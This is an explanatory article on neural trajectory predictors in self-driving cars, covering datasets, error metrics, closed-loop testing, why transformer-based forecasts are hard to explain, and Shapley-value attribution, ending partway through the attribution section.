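# Black-box trajectory predictors in autonomous vehicles: why they are hard to explain and how their errors reach the planner

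## What a trajectory predictor does in a self-driving system

A trajectory predictor is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The vehicle needs these forecasts because other road users keep moving while it acts. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, and a gap in traffic that is open now may have closed by the time it gets there. The ego vehicle is the one running the software, and an agent is any other road user whose motion the software forecasts, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. The planner is the component that uses these forecasts to choose the ego vehicle's path and speed.

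Most recent predictors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that engineers fit to recorded traffic. One well-known model, MotionTransformer, has 65 million of them. Such a network is called a black box because engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read the computation in between as a set of reasons. An engineer investigating a near miss who cannot tell why the predictor produced one forecast rather than another does not know what to repair. When a forecast is wrong, the planner's response determines whether the result is unnecessary sudden braking or a collision.

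### From sensors to steering

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) describes the usual self-driving system as a chain of perception, prediction and planning, with a controller at the end. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad et al., 2025), a survey of the field, puts a tracker between perception and prediction.

Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. An oncoming car, for example, is listed as a box with a position, size and heading, plus a label for the type of object. The tracker matches the boxes with those from earlier moments to produce a track for each object, which records its positions over the last second or more. From the tracks and a map, the predictor computes possible future paths for each agent. The planner then searches for a path for the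 ego vehicle that makes progress, keeps the ride smooth and stays clear of the forecast positions, within the limits of the vehicle's physics and the traffic rules. The controller converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the process repeats with new sensor readings.

Errors also pass from one module to the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, the predictor makes no forecast for that person and the planner does not account for them. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the tracker maintains a "ghost" track for an object that does not exist, and the planner receives a forecast for it.

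A modular system keeps these stages as separate programs and passes human-readable outputs between them, such as bounding boxes and paths. Engineers can test each stage alone. Bouzidi and colleagues list interpretability and safety validation among the reasons the design remains popular.

An end-to-end model is a single network, trained as one unit, that turns sensor data into a plan for the ego vehicle. It may also forecast what other agents will do, but nothing guarantees that the plan is based on those forecasts.

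Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses something in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single decoder that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the vehicle. The system also represents objects and road elements explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the checking layer steps in.

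### What goes in and what comes out

Bouzidi and colleagues define the predictor's input as a scene context made up of the recent states of the target agent and its neighbours, the layout of the road, and the traffic guidance in force, such as signals and speed limits. A state usually means position, velocity, heading and size, sampled several times a second. The history covers one to five seconds in the main driving datasets. The map contains lane centrelines, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, and is typically cropped to within 50 to 100 metres of the vehicle.

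*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared several simple predictors over an eight-second horizon. A rule that every vehicle keeps its present velocity missed the recorded path by 11.0 metres on average. A small recurrent network, which reads the motion history step by step, reduced the error to 2.63 metres, and adding the map, the signals and the interactions between agents reduced it to 1.34 metres. The networks had some advantage over the constant-velocity rule because each could offer six paths and the rule only one, but the two network results can be compared directly because both had six.

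The predictor offers several paths because the same past can lead to different futures. The oncoming car may be in a lane that allows both going straight and turning left, and both remain possible until the driver signals or starts to turn. The predictor assigns a probability to each alternative future, called a mode. Many networks also put a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped spread of likely positions, around every point of every mode.

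Forecasts in the public benchmarks reach three to eight seconds ahead. In Waymo's contest format, a predictor outputs up to six paths for each agent, each with a confidence value and sixteen positions half a second apart. That is at most 96 positions and six confidence values, and the predictor gives no other information about what the agent will do.

A marginal forecast covers one agent at a time. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* task, for example, the model forecasts a separate set of paths for each of up to eight agents. The forecast doesn't specify which agents' paths can occur together, so the most likely path for a car and the most likely path for a pedestrian can put both in the same place at the same time.

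A joint forecast predicts how several agents will move together in each possible future, or mode. In one mode a pedestrian crosses while a car waits, and in another the car goes first. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* task, a model predicts up to six such futures for a pair of interacting agents, and the benchmark scores the pair together.

Joint training seems to help mainly with predictions further into the future. Ettinger and colleagues trained one basic network both jointly and non-jointly, then tested the two versions on interacting vehicles. Both had an error of 0.65 metres at three seconds, but at eight seconds the joint version's error was 3.81 metres and the other's was 4.16 metres.

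### The public datasets

Trajectory prediction is unusual among machine-learning problems because the recorded data already contains the correct answers. In a ten-second recording of traffic, the last several seconds can be hidden from the model and used as the correct output. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) call this self-labelling in *Argoverse 2*. Researchers mostly use four datasets: the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (Ettinger and colleagues), Argoverse 2, nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) and ETH-UCY. nuScenes includes raw sensor data along with the labels. ETH-UCY is older and much smaller, and it records pedestrians instead of traffic.

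| Dataset | What it records | History given | Future to forecast | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | Tracks of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in six US cities, with 3D maps and signal states | 1 s | 8 s | Over 100,000 scenes of 20 s; 570 hours |
| Argoverse 2 (forecasting part) | Tracks of five kinds of moving agent in six US cities, with lane-level maps | 5 s | 6 s | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s; 763 hours |
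| nuScenes | Camera, lidar and radar data from Boston and Singapore, with maps and with 3D boxes for 23 object classes twice a second | 2 s | 6 s | 1,000 scenes of 20 s; 5.5 hours |
| ETH-UCY | Positions of pedestrians in five outdoor scenes, 2.5 times a second | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | About 1,500 trajectories |

*Where Do You Go?* (2025) explains that researchers using ETH-UCY train on four of its scenes, test on the fifth, and rotate until they have tested on every scene.

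The scenes in Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2 were selected from driving logs for difficult moments such as merges, unprotected turns and crowded crossings, because in most driving a car goes straight at a steady speed. An average error on these datasets is therefore an average over hard cases. The Waymo tracks are also cleaner than those available to a car on the road, because Ettinger and colleagues produced them offline with a labelling system that could use the whole recording, including what happened after each labelled moment. A predictor in a moving vehicle has to work from noisier tracks, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues warn that models built on the assumption of error-free input will do worse there.

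### Measuring the error

The standard scores compare forecast positions with recorded ones. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. When a predictor offers several modes, benchmarks use the versions called minADE and minFDE, which count only the closest mode. If $p^k_t$ is the position that mode $k$ gives for step $t$, and $r_t$ is the recorded position, then over $T$ steps

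$$\text{minADE}=\min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p^k_t-r_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k \lVert p^k_T-r_T\rVert .$$

In the earlier example of the oncoming car, the predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to a left turn (mode A) and 0.3 to going straight on (mode B). The car actually goes straight on at 5 metres per second. Positions are in metres, with distance along the lane first and distance to the car's left second.

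| Time | Recorded | Mode A (0.7) | Error of A | Mode B (0.3) | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | 1 m | (5, 0) | 0 m |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (7, 4) | 5 m | (9, 0) | 1 m |
| 3 s | (15, 0) | (9, 8) | 10 m | (13, 0) | 2 m |

Mode A has an average error of (1 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5.33 metres, and mode B of (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 metre. So minADE is 1 metre and minFDE is 2 metres. These are respectable scores, although the predictor gave most of its probability to a turn that never happened. Both scores would be the same if it had given mode A a probability of 0.99 and mode B 0.01.

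Published results show the same gap. Wilson and colleagues list BANet, the model that won the 2022 Argoverse 2 contest, with a minFDE of 1.36 metres when six paths count and 4.61 metres when only one does. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as they let a model submit more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigned to them. Another difficulty is that the recording contains only one future, even where several would have been reasonable. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, criticises average distance error as a test of driving for this reason.

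Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does take the stated uncertainty into account. It is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the position the agent in fact reached, so lower is better. For a Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (the matrix that describes the size and shape of the spread), the score for a recorded position $r$ is

$$-\log p(r)=\log\!\left(2\pi\sqrt{\det\Sigma}\right)+\tfrac12 d^2, \qquad d^2=(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu).$$

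The Mahalanobis distance $d$ is the size of the miss in units of the predicted spread. A forecast that misses by 2 metres scores 8.45 if its spread is half a metre in each direction and 3.72 if its spread is 2 metres, so the more confident forecast is penalised much more. If the miss is only 20 centimetres, the narrow forecast scores better, at 0.53 compared with 3.23 for the wide one. Bouzidi and colleagues report a variant, minNLL, that again keeps only the best mode.

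A predictor is well calibrated if the events it forecasts happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, when it gives a turn a probability of 0.7, the agent should turn about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration also applies to the spread around a predicted position. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) uses the fact that, for a correct two-dimensional Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The region where $d^2$ is at most 5.99 should therefore contain the true position 95 per cent of the time. If the figure is only 80 per cent, the predictor is over-confident, and the planner receives a danger zone that is too small.

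Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that training on NLL often fails to take care of this in practice, even though in theory the score is lowest when the forecast distribution is the true one. One term of the formula rewards a small spread and the other a large one, and a network can end up with a spread that is too small or too large.

A high rank in Waymo's contest is not evidence that a predictor's confidences are calibrated in the strict sense. Waymo ranks entries by a form of mean average precision, which sorts forecasts by confidence and checks whether those near the top came close to the recorded path. Ettinger and colleagues present mean average precision as a measure of confidence calibration, and it does penalise a confident miss, which minADE ignores. But Waymo states that only the relative ranking of the confidences counts and that they need not sum to one, so a team could halve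 every confidence in its entry and keep its place.

### Open loop and closed loop

All the scores above come from open-loop tests, in which the predictor receives a fixed recording and its outputs don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner acts on the forecasts, the ego vehicle moves, and the next input depends on where it went. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) explains that open-loop error leaves out how a forecast affects the vehicle's motion and what it observes afterwards.

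Bouzidi and colleagues built a closed-loop test for predictors on nuPlan, a simulator that starts from real driving logs. At every time step, the simulator supplies the recent history of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. The predictor forecasts the neighbours' motion, the planner chooses a path, and a controller steers a simple model of the car along it. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault sets it to 0. To keep the comparison between predictors fair, the other agents replayed their recorded motion instead of reacting to the ego vehicle, so the test was only partly closed-loop.

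In an open-loop contest, a predictor also makes only one forecast per scene, whereas on the road it makes new ones continuously. A predictor that favours a left turn at one moment, going straight at the next and then the turn again can have a good minADE each time. Standard open-loop scores don't measure this switching, but the planner has to deal with it.

The differences that decide the rankings are small. Bouzidi and colleagues note that 8 centimetres separated the top twenty entries on the Waymo leaderboard, and they found that better open-loop accuracy did not always bring better driving. Open-loop testing may still be useful, though. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no reliable link between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores. Using published results for eight driving systems, it found a rank correlation of 0.90 between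 closed-loop performance and a composite open-loop score that includes collisions and progress along the route. Eight systems are few, and the scores rate the ego vehicle's own path, not forecasts of other agents. Still, the result suggests that much of the trouble lies in measuring distance alone, which treats a two-metre error into the ego vehicle's lane the same as a two-metre error away from it.

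## Why a learned predictor's reasons are hard to trace

The simplest trajectory predictor assumes that an agent will keep moving exactly as it moved a moment ago. If $p^t$ is its present position and $p^{t-1}$ the one before, its last displacement is $\Delta=p^t-p^{t-1}$, and the forecast $n$ steps ahead is

$$\hat p^{\,t+n}=p^t+n\Delta .$$

If a pedestrian moved 0.5 metres east between the last two readings, taken 0.4 seconds apart, a rule that repeats the last displacement places them 6 metres further east after twelve steps, or 4.8 seconds. If they turn into a shop instead, the cause of the error is obvious because the rule cannot predict a turn. If the tracker put the last position 10 centimetres too far east, the forecast ends 1.3 metres too far east. The wrong starting point adds 0.1 metres, and twelve displacements that are each 0.1 metres too long add the other 1.2 metres. An engineer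 can trace any of the rule's errors this way on paper.

This constant-velocity rule was once hard to beat. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared it with leading neural networks of the time on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings. When each method made a single forecast, the rule's average displacement error was 0.39 metres, while the two best networks had errors of 0.44 and 0.45. When each method made twenty forecasts and only the closest counted, a version of the rule with random changes of direction had an error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for the Social GAN network.

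Schöller and colleagues' finding that a constant-velocity rule could outperform learned predictors applies to pedestrians and to the models of its time. They thought vehicles might be more predictable because they move in highly structured surroundings. Ettinger and colleagues found that even a small recurrent network did much better than the rule on Waymo's traffic data. Driving therefore seems to need learned predictors, whose outputs can't be explained by a pencil-and-paper calculation.

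The failures that Schöller and colleagues examined in their own networks show that even a very small network's reasons can be hard to trace. One network had two hidden layers of 60 and 30 units, about 3,600 parameters in all, and its only input was a pedestrian's past positions. Trained on four scenes and tested on a fifth, outside a hotel, it had an average error of 1.59 metres. Most people in the training scenes walked horizontally across the coordinate grid, while most at the hotel walked vertically, and the network had learned to expect horizontal movement. The error fell to 0.45 metres when the researchers gave the network relative movements instead of absolute positions, and to 0.30 metres when they also randomly rotated the training paths.

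They traced the fault by plotting the data and retraining. Inspecting the parameters would have revealed very little. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) attribute the opacity of neural networks to their size and high level of abstraction. Size makes the problem worse, but a network whose parameters would fit on a few printed pages was already hard to explain.

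### How a transformer compresses the scene

Many modern predictors are transformers, networks that repeatedly pass information between the elements of their input. Two well-documented examples are Wayformer, developed at Waymo (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022, *Wayformer*), and MotionTransformer (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*). Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2025) point out in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* that a predictor can still be a black box even when its inputs and outputs are in a readable format.

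The input is a set of vectors (lists of numbers), with one for each agent's state at each past moment. The road becomes polylines, short chains of points with a type such as "lane centre". MotionTransformer takes the 768 polylines nearest to the agent whose path it is forecasting, each covering about 10 metres of road. Both models shift and rotate the scene to centre it on that agent.

Some of the evidence is lost before it reaches the predictor. Nayakanti and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse description of the scene misses visual cues from pedestrians and the angle of a car's wheels. If a pedestrian glances over their shoulder before stepping out, the glance isn't in the numerical input, so an explanation built from that input can't include it.

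MotionTransformer summarises each agent's history in a single vector. A small network processes each past moment separately, and the model keeps only the largest value of each feature across those moments. One feature may come from half a second ago and another from the present, but the later layers receive no record of which moment supplied each value.

Next comes attention, the operation that mixes the vectors. Leaving out some scaling and the fact that several copies run in parallel, one attention layer replaces each vector $z_i$ with

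$$z_i'=z_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vz_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Qz_i\cdot Kz_j)}{\sum_m\exp(Qz_i\cdot Kz_m)} .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of numbers set during training. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $Qz_i$ and $Kz_j$ match well, and it sets how much vector $j$ contributes to vector $i$. A car's vector might therefore take in information from the traffic light, the lane and the vehicle in front.

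Each layer adds together the contributions to a car's vector, and the sum doesn't show how much came from each source. For example, one number in the vector might rise when the car is likely to slow down. If a red light adds 0.6 to it and a braking car ahead adds 0.4, the next layer receives 1.0, just as it would if the light had added 0.1 and the braking car 0.9. An engineer who records the attention weights can recover the split for that single layer. But the vector of the car ahead has usually absorbed information about the red light in an earlier layer, so part of its 0.4 comes from the light. MotionTransformer has six such layers in its encoder, the half of the network that processes the scene. Each layer restricts a vector to its 16 nearest neighbours, but over six layers information can still travel across much of the scene.

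Designers can delay the mixing. Nayakanti and colleagues describe a design called late fusion, in which separate encoders process the agent's history, the other agents, the road and the traffic lights. Only the decoder, which produces the paths, combines this information. In early fusion, a single encoder mixes everything from the start. Late fusion was the most accurate among the fastest models, which ran in under 16 milliseconds. Early fusion was best among models with few parameters, and the choice hardly mattered with more parameters. The team used early fusion for its benchmark entries because it was simpler to build.

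That choice makes the network harder to inspect. *Words in Motion* (2024), a study of what such networks represent internally, used an early-fusion Wayformer and therefore examined the values computed in the part that processes motion data before the fusion.

Wayformer also compresses its input. With the settings for Waymo's dataset, a scene can supply up to 1,579 vectors: 11 for the agent's own history, 704 for 64 neighbours, 352 for 32 traffic lights and 512 for the road. The benchmark model's first layer condenses them into 192 vectors of 256 numbers each. Nayakanti and colleagues found that this kind of compression made models two to sixteen times faster with little or no loss of accuracy. But none of the 192 vectors stands for a particular pedestrian or lane. Together they form the latent representation, whose contents researchers have tried to identify with methods such as sparse autoencoders.

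### How the network turns the scene into paths

The decoder begins with 64 learned queries, vectors that are the same for every scene. Each query draws information from the latent representation by attention and becomes one mode, with a probability and a path. MotionTransformer repeats this six times. After each round, it collects the 128 road polylines closest to the current path and uses them to refine it. So the part of the map that shapes the final path depends on the network's earlier predictions.

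Before decoding, MotionTransformer forecasts a single rough path for every agent in the scene and feeds these paths back in as context. Engineers can plot the paths, but after eight seconds they end an average of 3.9 metres from the recorded positions. A wrong final forecast for one car may therefore start with a wrong rough forecast for another.

The output is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. For a position $o$ at time step $t$ the predicted density is

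$$P_t(o)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathcal N(o;\mu^k_t,\Sigma^k_t),$$

where $w_k$ is the probability of mode $k$, $\mu^k_t$ is the centre of its forecast at that step and $\Sigma^k_t$ is the spread around it. The obvious way to train such a model is to maximise this density at the recorded positions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, explain why practitioners don't: the modes tend to collapse onto nearly the same path. Instead, developers train only the mode that came closest to the recorded path $r$. If $h$ is that mode, the loss is

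$$L=-\log w_h-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\mathcal N(r_t;\mu^h_t,\Sigma^h_t).$$

In the example of the oncoming car, the straight path was the mode closest to the recording, so only that mode counts in the loss. Its probability of 0.3 contributes $-\log 0.3=1.20$, and training raises that probability and pulls the path towards the recording. The left turn loses probability, but its path does not enter the loss. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) applied this winner-take-all rule to driving early on, and Wu and colleagues list Wayformer and MotionTransformer's six-query variant among the models that use it.

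Wu and colleagues show that the rule closely resembles k-means clustering, a standard method that divides data points into groups and represents each group by its average. The best path for a mode is the average of all the recorded paths that fell closest to it:

$$\mu^k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i\in C_k} r^i .$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of recordings assigned to mode $k$, and $N_k$ is their number. A mode therefore covers whichever recordings the other modes do not. It need not correspond to a manoeuvre that a driver would recognise, and a single manoeuvre is often split between several modes.

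Splitting the probability of one manoeuvre across several modes can mislead anyone asking why a predictor made a particular forecast. Suppose that the network gives a car a 60 per cent chance of going straight on, divided equally among four modes that differ only in speed, and a 40 per cent chance of turning left, all in one mode. The left turn is then the most probable mode, and a developer may try to work out why the network predicted it, although the total probability favoured going straight. Wu and colleagues built a small artificial example with three clusters of data and found that the three most probable modes left one cluster uncovered. They partly fixed the problem by merging neighbouring modes or recomputing the probabilities after training, which improved the forecasts of several existing models without retraining.

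The last stage, which reduces 64 modes to the six that the benchmarks allow, can mislead in the same way. MotionTransformer drops paths that end within 2.5 metres of a more probable one. Wayformer groups nearby paths and takes weighted averages, so an output path may not match any single mode. A plausible future may be missing from the output either because the network never produced it or because this stage removed it.

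### Modes that change their meaning

Shi and colleagues tried to give modes a fixed meaning. They grouped the endpoints of recorded paths into 64 clusters for each type of agent and tied one query to each cluster's centre, called an intention point. Training updates the mode whose intention point is nearest to the recorded endpoint. They compared this design with a six-query variant that trains the mode whose predicted path is closest to the recorded one, and they write that the trained mode in this variant "may randomly switch" between queries. The fixed points gave a much better mean average precision on Waymo's validation data, 0.416 against 0.325. The six-query variant had the better minADE, 0.52 metres against 0.60, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its not needing a final selection step.

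The word "intention" overstates what these points represent. Shi and colleagues note that a row of the vehicle points lies straight ahead and differs only in speed. A point 40 metres ahead does not distinguish a driver who intends to continue from one who intends to park there. The points are also the same in every scene, whether or not a road leads to them, so *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) proposes generating new ones for each scene.

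Even a mode with a stable meaning can gain or lose probability from one moment to the next, because the loss has no term that rewards agreement with the previous forecast. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a test for this. It classifies each forecast for a pair of agents by whether they pass each other clockwise or counter-clockwise. A single change over time is acceptable, since the model may be correcting itself, but a change and a change back counts as inconsistent. In one scene it analyzes, the forecast switched more than once, and in 9 of 11 frames it left out a way of passing that was still feasible. One scene can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an explanation such as "the predictor expected the car to yield" may be true for only a tenth of a second.

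### Several reasons that fit one forecast

Even if an engineer could follow every number through the network, the recordings it learned from would still allow different reasons for the same behaviour. For example, two predictors could make the same predictions on those recordings for a car approaching a junction, one based on the traffic light and the other on what the vehicle in front does.

| Scene | Predictor that relies on the light | Predictor that relies on the car ahead |
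|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead brakes | Stop | Stop |
| Green light, car ahead drives on | Go | Go |
| Red light, car ahead runs it | Stop | Go |
| Green light, car ahead brakes to park | Go | Stop |

Ordinary traffic consists almost entirely of scenes like those in the top two rows, where both predictors have the same loss, so training may produce either one or a blend of the two. They differ only in the rare scenes, and in the one where a car runs a red light, the difference could cause a crash.

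Schöller and colleagues measured how strongly such cues overlap in pedestrian data. The successive displacements in a walker's history had correlations between 0.91 and 1.0, so each carried nearly the same information. Networks that received only the latest displacement did as well as those with the full history (average errors of 0.41 and 0.42 metres for the small network). Adding the past positions of the twelve nearest neighbours raised the error from 0.42 to 0.47 metres, and even their true future positions gave 0.44. An explanation that names a neighbour just because the network received the neighbour's track is therefore a guess. The same overlap complicates methods that measure each input's contribution to a prediction, such as Shapley values.

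Each scene in the data has only one recorded future, which makes predictions harder to explain as well as to score. If a driver slowed for a pedestrian, the data do not show what the driver intended or would have done had the pavement been empty. Nayakanti and colleagues describe a driver as carrying out one of many possible intents that an observer cannot know. In image recognition, a person can point to the part of a photograph that contains a dog, but nobody has a comparable label for why a car slowed down. An annotator who watches the recording can only offer a plausible explanation.

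A model's reasons for a forecast may differ from the road user's reasons for acting. An engineer can test whether the forecast depends on a traffic light by changing the light from red to green in the input and running the model again. If the forecast changes from "stop" to "go", the model depended on the light in that scene. The test cannot show that the new forecast is right, because there is no recording of the same driver at the same moment with a green light. Checking an explanation against what people find reasonable tests whether the model's reasons sound like a driver's, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

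### Asking "why this path?"

Questions about a predictor's reasons are often incomplete. "Why did the predictor expect a left turn?" can mean why it expected a turn rather than a stop, or a turn rather than driving straight on, and the answers may have nothing in common.

A simplified case shows how this works. A network usually gives every mode a score and converts the scores $s_k$ into probabilities,

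$$w_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{w_a}{w_b}=s_a-s_b .$$

Suppose a green signal adds 1.5 to a predictor's scores for turning left and for going straight, and nothing to its score for stopping. The car's position in a lane marked for turns adds 0.85 to the score for turning left only. The scores are then 2.35, 1.5 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06. Most of the left turn's advantage over stopping (1.5 of 2.35) comes from the signal. All of its advantage over going straight comes from the lane, because the signal adds the same amount to both scores. An explanation that lists the signal as the most important input is therefore correct when the left turn is compared with stopping, but wrong when it is compared with going straight.

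Real networks do not add up their evidence this neatly, but the point still holds because any probability depends on all the alternatives. The international standard for AI terminology, ISO 22989, which Okanovic and colleagues quote, defines explainability as the property of expressing important factors that influence a decision in a way that humans can understand. A list of factors could meet that definition without showing which alternative they counted against.

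### When the fault lies before the predictor

A forecast can also be wrong because the predictor received incorrect information about the scene. With the constant-velocity rule, an engineer could calculate the effect of a misplaced position by multiplying by twelve. A transformer combines the same misplaced position with dozens of neighbours and hundreds of pieces of road, and the error may grow, shrink or shift the forecast from one mode to another. Afterwards, the engineer sees a car that turned when it was predicted to go straight, so the input error looks like a failure of prediction.

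If the tracker reported the car's heading a few degrees off, the straight forecast may have been reasonable given that input. Engineers can check by correcting the track and running the predictor again, provided they have a better track, such as one labelled offline from the whole recording. They can't do this for information the object list leaves out, such as the pedestrian's glance, because there is no entry to correct.

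*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that input quality matters. The models forecast the path of Waymo's own manually driven vehicle more accurately than the paths of other vehicles. The researchers attribute this to the lack of perception noise in the data on Waymo's vehicle, since a car's own position and speed can be obtained without having to detect it.

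### What larger predictors change

Predictors have grown since Wayformer, whose experiments covered models of 0.3 to 20 million parameters. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of 0.9 to 118 million parameters on 447,000 hours of driving, nearly 800 times as much as in the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Error and the number of failed scenarios in closed-loop simulation both fell steadily with scale. For a given amount of training compute, the best predictor was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so predictors may stay relatively small for a while.

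These models use Wayformer's early-fusion encoder, so history, map and neighbours mix as before. The output works differently. The model forecasts eight agents together, one short move at a time, much as a language model writes one word after another:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{8}p(a^m_t\mid A_{<t},S).$$

$S$ is the scene, $a^m_t$ is the move of agent $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is all earlier moves of all eight agents. Each agent makes 22 moves over eleven seconds. Training increases the probability of the move each agent actually made, so it doesn't use the closest-mode rule and avoids the distorted probabilities that rule causes.

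To compute the standard accuracy scores, though, the researchers reintroduce modes by drawing 64 random futures from the model and clustering them into 12 paths, each with a probability. A car may yield in one of those futures because a simulated pedestrian stepped into the road four moves earlier. A reader can follow that sequence of moves, which is a real improvement over 64 opaque queries. But the reason for each move is still hidden in the network, and every sampled future contains 176 moves to explain.

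| Source of opacity | Where it arises | What more scale does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cues, such as a glance | Object list passed on by perception | Nothing, unless the inputs become richer |
| History, map and neighbours mixed in the same numbers | Encoder | Adds more layers of mixing |
| Modes without a fixed meaning | Decoder, loss and final selection | Little by itself; move-by-move models avoid the closest-mode loss but still cluster their samples |
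| Cues that nearly always occur together | Training recordings | Helps if the data include more of the rare scenes that separate them |
| One recorded future, no recorded intention | Training recordings | Improves probabilities over many similar scenes, but never shows the alternative for one scene |
| "Why?" without a stated alternative | The question | Nothing |
| Errors inherited from perception | Detection and tracking | Nothing directly |

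There may also be a limit to how far the error can fall. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the gains from scale began to flatten, and a curve with an added constant fitted their results much better than one that kept falling towards zero. The constant could mean that some of what drivers do can't be predicted from the inputs, but the researchers lean towards attributing it to the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples or the basic set of perception features. If a driver's choice was unpredictable, a forecast that gave it a low probability may contain no fault, and investigators who insist on finding a cause will probably settle on a false one.

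Work from 2026 has not settled on a different way to represent modes. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) generates modes one after another instead of all at once, but each is still a learned latent vector. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) instead identifies explicit behavioural modes by clustering before it generates any path, but leaves extension to real-world datasets and multiple agents to future work.

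Language models can write out a rationale along with the forecast. In their survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) present this as a new layer of transparency. The text is easy to read, but like any other explanation, it needs to be tested against how the model made the forecast. A model could write that a car is yielding to a pedestrian even though it predicted the car's path from speed alone.

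## Measuring which inputs a predictor uses

A researcher can test whether a forecast depended on a pedestrian or only on the car's own speed by removing an input and measuring the effect. Feature attribution uses such measurements to assign each input a share of the credit for the forecast. Assigning these shares is complicated because the effect of removing one input depends on which others the predictor still has.

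### Dividing the credit

Suppose a predictor forecasts a car's path from the car's own history and one neighbour's track. A researcher runs it with each combination of these inputs and records the average error.

| Inputs available | Error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 m |
| History only | 2 m |
| Neighbour only | 9 m |
| Both | 1.5 m |

The neighbour's track reduces the error by 1 metre when the predictor has no other input, but by only 0.5 metres when it already has the history. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages each input's error reduction over the possible orders of adding the inputs. If the history is added first, it reduces the error by 8 metres and the neighbour's track then reduces it by another 0.5. If the neighbour's track is added first, it reduces the error by 1 metre and the history then reduces it by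 another 7.5. The Shapley value is therefore (8 + 7.5) / 2 = 7.75 metres for the history and (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 metres for the neighbour's track, which add up to the total reduction of 8.5 metres.

For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, let $v(S)$ be the improvement when the predictor has only the inputs in $S$. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

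The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

The averaging in Shapley values matters when inputs carry overlapping information, as the traffic light and the braking car ahead do. Suppose a predictor has an error of 4 metres with neither cue and 1 metre with either or both. Removing either cue alone leaves the error unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Each cue has a Shapley value of 1.5 metres, because it reduces the error by 3 metres when added first and by nothing when added second.

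The method takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every input. A scene with 24 neighbours has nearly 17 million combinations, so researchers usually sample some of the orders in which inputs can be added.

### What to explain, and how to remove an input

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings many methods that explain a model by removing inputs into one framework. It classifies them by how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the results. Using Shapley values determines only how the results are summarised.

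A researcher can attribute either the model's output or its error to the inputs, and the two can give opposite answers. For example, a pedestrian near the kerb may shift a car's forecast from driving on to stopping. Attributing the output gives the pedestrian a large share of the credit. If the driver in fact drove on, attributing the error gives the pedestrian a negative score, because the forecast would have been better without them. Attributing the error also requires a recording of what happened next, which an engineer has when investigating an incident but the autonomous vehicle does not have when making the forecast.

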